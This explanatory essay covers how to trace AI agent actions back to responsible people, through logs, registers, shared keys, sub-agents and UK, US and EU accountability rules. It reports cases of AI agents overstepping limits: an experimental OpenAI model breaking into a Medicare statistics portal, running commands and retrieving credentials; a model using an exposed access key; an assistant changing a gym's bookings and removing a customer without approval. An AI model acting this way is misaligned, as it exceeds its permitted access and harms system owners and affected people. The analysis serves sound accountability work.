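Suppose Ben's shift ends at noon and Chloe takes over. A look-up as of 12:04 correctly returns Chloe, but buyer-3 dropped the word "pairs" at 11:58, while Ben was watching. Ben could have noticed the bad instruction, and Chloe had the last chance to stop the order, so the investigator has to look up who was at the desk at the time of each log line. The register may also contain only the planned shifts. If Chloe arrived at 12:10, the register would still name her at 12:04, so a record of who had logged in at the desk would be better evidence.

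An action taken with a shared key can still be traced to one agent or person if the logs can be matched. Suppose six of Fennick's agents and two of its staff all use k-31, and Orrin's log has no agent code. Orrin can trace an order to Fennick but can't tell which agent or person placed it. Fennick can, as long as its own log includes Orrin's order number. Otherwise, it would have to match the two logs by time, item and quantity. An order for 400 cartons of gloves would be easy to pick out that way, but two shops' orders for 8 cartons in the same minute would be hard to tell apart.

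If the model provider switches the name stock-model from version 5.1 to version 5.2 at noon, version 5.2 places the order at 12:04. But version 5.1 wrote the bad instruction at 11:58, so going back to it wouldn't fix the problem. Version 5.2 is still relevant, because a better model might have flagged an order for 400 cartons. The investigator needs the model version for both log lines to see this.

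Suppose instead that Fennick's system deletes sub-17 from the agent register at 12:06, when it finishes. The log line from 11:58 still shows that buyer-3 started it. But if Fennick logs only what agents do in outside systems, and not when they start each other, the log doesn't connect sub-17 to buyer-3. Nian and colleagues describe the same gap in a log that includes an agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that began the task. A simple remedy is to write the parent agent and the task number into every log line that a sub-agent produces.

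A reused ID is more dangerous than a deleted one because it can lead to the wrong sub-agent. If Fennick starts numbering its sub-agents from 1 every morning, there will be a sub-17 on most days. Dates are enough to tell them apart if only one sub-17 runs at a time, but not if each shop numbers its own sub-agents and two shops have a sub-17 running at 12:04. Fennick would then need longer codes that include the shop, or random codes long enough not to repeat.

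Expired IDs can also cause false alarms. If Orrin's system is busy and doesn't log the order until 12:09, sub-17 will already have finished. A look-up as of 12:09 then finds no such agent, so it might seem that an impostor used its code. Fennick's log shows that the order left at 12:04, so a queue at Orrin would explain the mismatch.

Joining the records is hardest when another company runs the sub-agent. Suppose buyer-3 passes the job to an ordering agent at Quill, a purchasing service. Orrin's log now leads to Quill's key. Quill has the sub-agent's instructions, the name of its model and the list of staff who were watching it. Fennick has only Rosa's request and buyer-3's message to Quill. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Fennick can't search Quill's log, so it needs a contract that requires Quill to put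 Fennick's task number in its own records, keep them for a set time and answer questions about them.

Agents already cause trouble in other firms' systems. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, relayed an ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. In a case like this, the gym holds the record of the changes, while the user and the assistant's provider hold the record of the request.

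### How losses multiply

Suppose Fennick's look-ups return the right answer 99% of the time for firms, 98% for models, 95% for agents and 90% for staff on duty. These rates are invented, and each looks respectable. A full explanation of an order needs all four, and if the failures are independent, the chance of getting them all is:

```
0.99 x 0.98 x 0.95 x 0.90 = 0.83
```

About 17 orders in 100 would have at least one gap. Improving the weakest register helps most. Raising the staff register from 90% to 99% would increase the share of orders without gaps to 91%, while making the firm register perfect would increase it only to 84%. If Quill ran the sub-agent and answered 90% of Fennick's questions, the share would fall to 75%. Finding only the firm and the agent takes fewer look-ups and would work 94% of the time.

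A failed look-up can also return a wrong answer instead of nothing. If every failure in the staff register returns the wrong name, Fennick will have what looks like a full explanation for about 92 orders in 100, but 9 of those will name the wrong person, and the investigator won't know which.

Failures often share a cause. One server may hold several registers, or Fennick may launch a new agent in a hurry and forget to list it anywhere. With the same four rates, the total can range from 82%, if no two failures fall on the same order (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18 failures in 100), to 90%, if all the other failures fall on orders where the staff look-up also fails. So 83% is close to the worst case, and clustered failures raise the average.

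But the average doesn't show which orders can't be explained. Suppose sub-agents place one order in ten, and those are exactly the orders Fennick can't explain. Fennick can then explain 90% of its orders but none that a sub-agent placed. If sub-agents also make most of the mistakes, Fennick usually won't be able to explain the orders that people ask about.

Backups are also less useful when the same cause can make them all fail. If Fennick keeps two copies of a log and each is unavailable 5% of the time, both will be unavailable only 0.25% of the time if they fail independently, but 5% if they're on the same server and always fail together. Orrin's log is a good second record of the order because a failure at Fennick is unlikely to affect it.

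Fennick could avoid assuming independence by picking 200 past orders at random and trying to trace each one from the delivery note to Rosa, Ben and Aisha. Nian and colleagues propose a similar measure, the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. Fennick should also trace every order that led to a complaint, because the random sample will contain few of them.

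### A name in the record, or a code that Fennick looks up?

Orrin can find Fennick in its own register, but it needs Fennick's help to get from sub-17 to Rosa. Fennick's agents could avoid this by putting Rosa's and Aisha's names in every order. Or they could send a meaningless code, such as R7Q2, which Fennick would resolve on request. Similarly, US regulators now ask the broker to identify the customer behind an order in the CAT.

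If sub-17 has started ordering ladders at 12:05 and is still running, Orrin can't wait days for an answer. Names are faster, but Rosa may be serving a customer and probably can't stop the agent anyway. Orrin needs to reach the agent desk, and a phone number for the desk in each order would be enough.

Codes protect privacy better than names, which would give each supplier a dated list of what Rosa asked for. For most orders, nobody will need to know who she is.

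The code is weak because Orrin has to trust Fennick to tell the truth about whose it is. Orrin will ask who R7Q2 is after the lorry has arrived, when Fennick knows what the answer might lead to. Fennick could blame a junior employee or say that it has deleted the entry. If the order had included a name, Fennick would have had to choose it before anyone knew about the mistake. The CAT has the same weakness, but the SEC requires brokers to keep customers' names and can inspect their books, while Orrin has no such power over Fennick.

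Fennick can commit to the name behind a code without revealing it. With each order, it would send a digest of the code, Rosa's name and a long random number. If Orrin later asks who R7Q2 is, Fennick discloses the name and the random number, and Orrin recalculates the digest, which won't match if Fennick has changed the name. Without the random number, Orrin could hash the names of all Fennick's employees until one matched, just as an attacker could unscramble the CAT's tax numbers by hashing every possible number. Fennick could still refuse to answer or use a false name from the start, but it could put a false name in a named record just as easily.

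Orrin might also doubt the rest of Fennick's log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels:

- no protection
- append-only, so that nobody can delete or reorder entries
- hash-chained, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it
- signed, so that outsiders can check entries without relying on the system that made them

Even a signature isn't enough if Fennick controls both the log and the signing key, because it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Doing this undetected would be harder if Fennick sent Orrin a digest of the whole log every day.

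The code seems the better choice for trade between ordinary firms if it comes with the desk's phone number, the digest and a deadline for answering. Names make more sense where a delay could injure someone, or where the firm might soon close and its register might be lost.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned about it in September.

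*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. During training and evaluation, OpenAI set an experimental internal model the task of finding out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. This model didn't have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

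Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
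| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email.

OpenAI traced the breach from its own records. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it started reviewing earlier training and evaluation to find other organisations its models had affected. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, with help from its own AI models.

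In the glove case, Fennick learns from the lorry that something is wrong, and the investigator works backwards from the order number. Services Australia had no comparable sign of its breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. According to that email, the model had got in "without a private account or password", so there was no equivalent of k-31 to look up.

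OpenAI's agents also accessed other Australian government sites, and some of those cases resemble the altered versions of the glove order. At the Victorian Department of Health, the agents used an exposed access key they found. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they retrieved statistics through other companies' browsing and download services. A website's log of such requests would normally lead to the key's owner or the browsing or download service, not to OpenAI.

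The notice came late partly because the breach went unnoticed for weeks and partly because OpenAI waited. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia for another 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting the organisations affected. He said it had learned that telling them early is better, even with partial information. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff found it about a day and a half later in a daily check.

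The extra time didn't produce a complete account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the account that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

A legal reporting deadline might have shortened the 29 days, but better identifiers wouldn't have, because OpenAI already knew which of its models had acted and which site it had entered. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. A deadline that ran from the day a company documents an incident would cover the 29 days but not the 54 before them, and a company could delay the start by not searching its logs.

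## Is the person named by the record the person responsible?

Fennick's investigator traced the glove order to three people. Rosa asked for the gloves, Ben was on the desk that watches the agents, and Aisha answers for buyer-3. All three look-ups could be correct without any of them having done anything wrong, because a match between a code and a name can support three quite different claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What else an investigator needs |
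|---|---|---|
| Someone used this person's credentials | The code in the log and the register entry for that moment | Evidence that it was the person, not a colleague, a thief or an agent |
| This person had authority over the action | A dated role, mandate or delegation | The limits of the authority, and whether the person could use it in practice |
| This person is at fault | Very little in the codes themselves | What the person knew, what they could have done, and what a careful person would have done |

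If the order had gone through under Rosa's password, that would show only that someone or something had logged in as Rosa. The investigator would still want to know which computer sent the order, whether Rosa was at work, and whether an agent had her password stored in its settings.

Showing that someone had authority takes a different kind of record. Fennick's register lists Aisha as buyer-3's supervisor, but that could mean she can switch it off, that she approved its purpose a year ago, or that someone had to fill in the field and typed her name. The investigator would look for the document that gave her the job, its date and its spending limit, and check whether her account could change what buyer-3 does. A thief could log in with Rosa's password without having any authority, and Aisha had authority although her code appears in neither firm's log.

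Fault is a judgement about how someone behaved. Ben is at fault only if watching for odd orders was part of his job, his screen showed this one, he had time to stop it, and a careful person at that desk would have stopped it. If the screen showed 900 orders an hour and flagged none of them, he probably isn't at fault. Someone can also be at fault without appearing in any of the records. Orrin counts GL-9 in cartons, and if the Fennick employee who connected the two systems never checked the unit, they made that mistake months before Rosa's request.

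European trade reports record who was "primarily responsible" for a decision, which is easy to confuse with who was at fault, but a trader can be primarily responsible for a good trade.

### Naming someone before anything goes wrong

After a failure, everyone involved can blame someone else. One remedy is to decide in advance who will have to explain a failure. The UK built its Senior Managers Regime on this idea after the 2008 financial crisis, applying it to banks in March 2016 and later to other financial firms.

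The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) explains how it works. A bank that wants to appoint a senior manager must send the regulators a statement of the areas that person will manage, and must send a new one whenever those responsibilities change significantly. It must also keep a map of how it divides responsibilities among its staff. If the bank later breaks a rule, the FCA can take action against a manager under the "duty of responsibility", but it has to prove all of the following:

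- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible, at the time, for managing the activity in which it happened.
- The manager didn't take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The statement of responsibilities helps to prove a manager's authority but isn't conclusive. The FCA also looks at how the firm worked in practice, using emails, meeting minutes and phone recordings. To prove fault as well, it has to show what a competent manager would have done at that time and in that job. It may ask whether the manager delegated work to someone with enough skill and seniority, supervised them afterwards, and understood the business well enough to notice trouble. A manager who wasn't a party to a court case can still dispute its finding that the firm broke a rule.

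Managers can also be held responsible when another company runs the technology. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a supplier had built and operated, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether the supplier was ready. The PRA relied on a conduct rule, not the duty of responsibility, but the test was again whether the executive had taken reasonable steps. A manager who answers for an agent that runs on another company's model is in much the same position.

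FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires US brokerages to assign every registered person to a supervisor and make reasonable efforts to check that supervisors are qualified. A brokerage must also record the supervisors' names and the dates each held the role, and keep that record for at least three years. If a customer complained about something a broker did on 3 March, FINRA could find out who supervised the broker that day, even if someone else had taken over since.

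Under the rule, Maria also can't supervise her own work, report to Dana, or let Dana decide her pay. A small firm that can't meet these requirements must write down why and explain how its supervision works instead. The rule assigns supervisors only to people, so agent-desk-7 doesn't get its own, but the brokerage must still supervise the people who use the agent and the business it works in. The brokerage keeps "final responsibility" for supervision, so it can't meet its duty just by naming Maria as a supervisor.

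The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, usually a company, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It doesn't require the deployer to record their names in the system's log. The oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

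### Does this work when software decides?

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published in July 2026, expects firms and consumers to hand more financial decisions to AI. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led the review, said that the existing rules assumed "decisions made by people, approved by people", as the trade publication Health & Protection reported.

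The review still found little wrong with the Senior Managers Regime. According to the law firm Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and the review concluded that the model works well where AI has less autonomy. The review asked the FCA to clarify how the regime applies when several systems share a decision, and to have firms show their results through continuous monitoring instead of one-off checks.

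In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the central message for firms was that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

Even when it is clear who has to answer, managers need to know what would count as a good answer. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collected examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said it did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, also found it hard to say what "reasonable steps" are for AI tools, but thought past cases about moving IT systems provided part of the answer. On that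 view, a manager should at least think carefully about what the tool is for before the firm starts using it.

This guidance may be enough for the glove order. A supervisor who let an agent spend £40,000 with no cap and no approval step would struggle to call that reasonable. The guidance is less useful if Aisha had set sensible limits and buyer-3 got round them in a way nobody had seen before.

### Blaming whoever is nearest

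In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish gave the best-known argument against assuming that the named person is responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to a failure in an automated system can instead protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, despite having had little control over what happened.

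One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it look closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency water, and they took much of the blame, although the panel had misled them.

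Ben could easily become Fennick's crumple zone. His name is on the register for 12:04, and he didn't press the button that could stop sub-17. These facts hold even if the order was on his screen for two seconds among hundreds of others. Dana would be in a similar position after approving fifty share sales in a minute, because the log would contain fifty approvals that look like fifty decisions.

A rule that every agent must have a named human makes it more likely that the named person will be blamed for actions they weren't responsible for, because the record will always name someone. Baron's survey offers a little evidence to the contrary. It suggests that firms rarely hold the user who started an agent responsible, but a company's view may change after an expensive mistake.

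The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame people for something only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had some control over it. Matthias argued that these conditions are not met with machines that learn, because their behaviour depends partly on their experience after they leave the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. If nobody could have known what the machine would do, it seems unfair to blame anyone for it, and society must either accept this gap in responsibility or stop using such machines.

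Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, and Matthias worries that there may be no responsible person. People like Ben are exposed to both problems. If an agent does something that nobody could have predicted, customers and managers will still want someone to blame, and they will find his name in the log.

Some accountability gaps are much easier to close than the one Matthias describes. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each handover from one agent to another a potential accountability gap, partly because firms rarely spell out who is accountable across a chain of agents. A firm can close that kind of gap by keeping a register and deciding who is in charge, but this wouldn't close Matthias's gap, because even a complete register wouldn't make the agent more predictable.

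The gap gets smaller if we ask whether Aisha could have predicted this kind of error. She could have predicted that an agent placing thousands of orders would get some quantities wrong, and that a spending cap would limit the damage, even though she couldn't have predicted that buyer-3 would drop the word "pairs" at 11:58 on 3 November. The duty of responsibility applies to earlier choices, such as whether to set a cap, and doesn't require a manager to have foreseen the particular error.

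### When nobody is at fault

Sometimes an agent will do harm even though everyone took reasonable steps. Someone still has to pay for the loss, and the firm is the obvious candidate. Employers already pay for many mistakes their employees make at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. GLEIF argues that the same is broadly true of agents. Its paper concludes that existing law can allocate responsibility, but that firms lack a practical way to prove who delegated what.

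Making the firm pay answers Matthias on compensation, because nobody has to be morally to blame. It also eases the pressure on Ben, since Orrin can recover its money without proving that he was careless. But it doesn't help if the firm is a shell company with no assets. A large firm might also treat the occasional bill as a cost of doing business, which was part of the original reason for holding individual managers to account.

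### Who has to prove it?

A compromise is to presume that the named person is responsible unless they show otherwise. The UK nearly did this in its original plan for the Senior Managers Regime, which would have required managers to show that they had taken reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that the statements of responsibilities would make it difficult for managers to deny that an area was theirs, so cases would depend on whether they had taken those steps. In 2016, Parliament instead passed a duty of responsibility that left the burden of proof with the regulators.

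The case for a presumption depends on who has the evidence. A senior manager can order reports, keep minutes and demand explanations, so they have a fair chance of proving they acted sensibly. Ben can't do any of this. The proof that his screen was flooded with orders is in Fennick's logs, and Fennick may prefer to blame him. A presumption against him would make it a rule to blame operators for failures they had little control over.

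It would be fairer to apply a presumption only to people who control the records, and to give anyone named in the log a right to see those records. The UK's decision to leave the burden of proof with regulators is workable because, unlike Ben, they can demand a bank's files. Orrin can't demand them either, and might reasonably want Fennick to have to prove that its controls worked.

### Someone who can stop the agent

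The risk to Ben also depends on what his role allows him to do. Article 26(2) and the FINRA rule both require the person in charge of oversight to have authority. A firm could test whether the person named in its register has that authority by asking them to stop the agent during normal operations. If Aisha has to file a ticket and wait two days, she can answer questions about the agent but lacks the authority to oversee it.

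Even a working stop button gives Ben only partial control. He could have stopped the glove order between 11:58 and 12:04, but he couldn't have changed buyer-3's spending limit or decided that it shouldn't place orders at all. Those decisions belong to Aisha or her boss. It makes sense to record both roles, and to ask Ben about those six minutes and Aisha about the limits he was working within.

The person responsible for a logged action may have acted before the log begins. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a misconfigured connection had let Claude models reach real outside systems during tests, although it also faulted the models' behaviour. A record of what the models did in those systems wouldn't identify whoever set up or checked the connection, so an investigator would need records of how Anthropic and any contractors prepared the tests.

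### Who would want the job?

If people are blamed because their names are in the record, they will change which names go in. A firm might list a junior employee as the supervisor of its agents to protect the executives who chose the agents. Careful employees might refuse the role, leaving it to those who haven't thought about what it involves.

The Senior Managers Regime gives some protection against firms naming junior staff as the people responsible. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and the FCA can use emails and minutes to find out who was actually in charge. If a bank listed a trainee as the person responsible for its agents, the FCA could still pursue the executive who ran the department.

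The government is now loosening parts of this system. In its response to a 2025 consultation, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), it says it will let regulators accept a notification instead of prior approval for some senior roles. Most respondents liked the idea, but a minority worried about unsuitable appointments made under pressure from, for example, a group's headquarters. That worry is close to the fear about juniors, though the published summary includes no case of this happening.

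The government will also repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave the matter to the regulators' rules. The FCA has already changed its own rules on the statements, as its *PS26/6* (2026) describes, and most of that package took effect on 24 April. The bill to change the law was in the House of Lords in July, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported that it was expected to pass by the end of the year.

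Firms had complained that they must update the statements for minor changes, such as temporary cover or a new reporting line. The complaint is reasonable, but a look-up is most likely to return the wrong person during temporary cover. Some respondents suggested recording small changes internally instead. That would be enough for an investigator, provided the entries are dated and the firm can't quietly edit them later.

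Some evidence suggests that people avoid roles like this. Several firms told the government that the UK's rules on individual accountability put off international candidates for senior jobs, particularly Americans. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering a consultation about reducing the regime's burden and the summary gives no numbers. They also blamed slow approvals and the UK's rules on delaying bonuses. However, most firms the PRA surveyed for its 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved behaviour. That survey has the opposite weakness, since few firms would want to tell their regulator that its rules had achieved nothing.

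Both sources concern well-paid executives with lawyers. Someone in Ben's job has less to gain from accepting the risk and is less able to defend a decision afterwards, so the effect could be stronger for them. Fennick could make the job more attractive by limiting how many agents one person watches and by promising not to punish anyone for stopping an agent that turns out to have been working properly. Without that promise, Ben would risk trouble whether he stopped the glove order or let it through.
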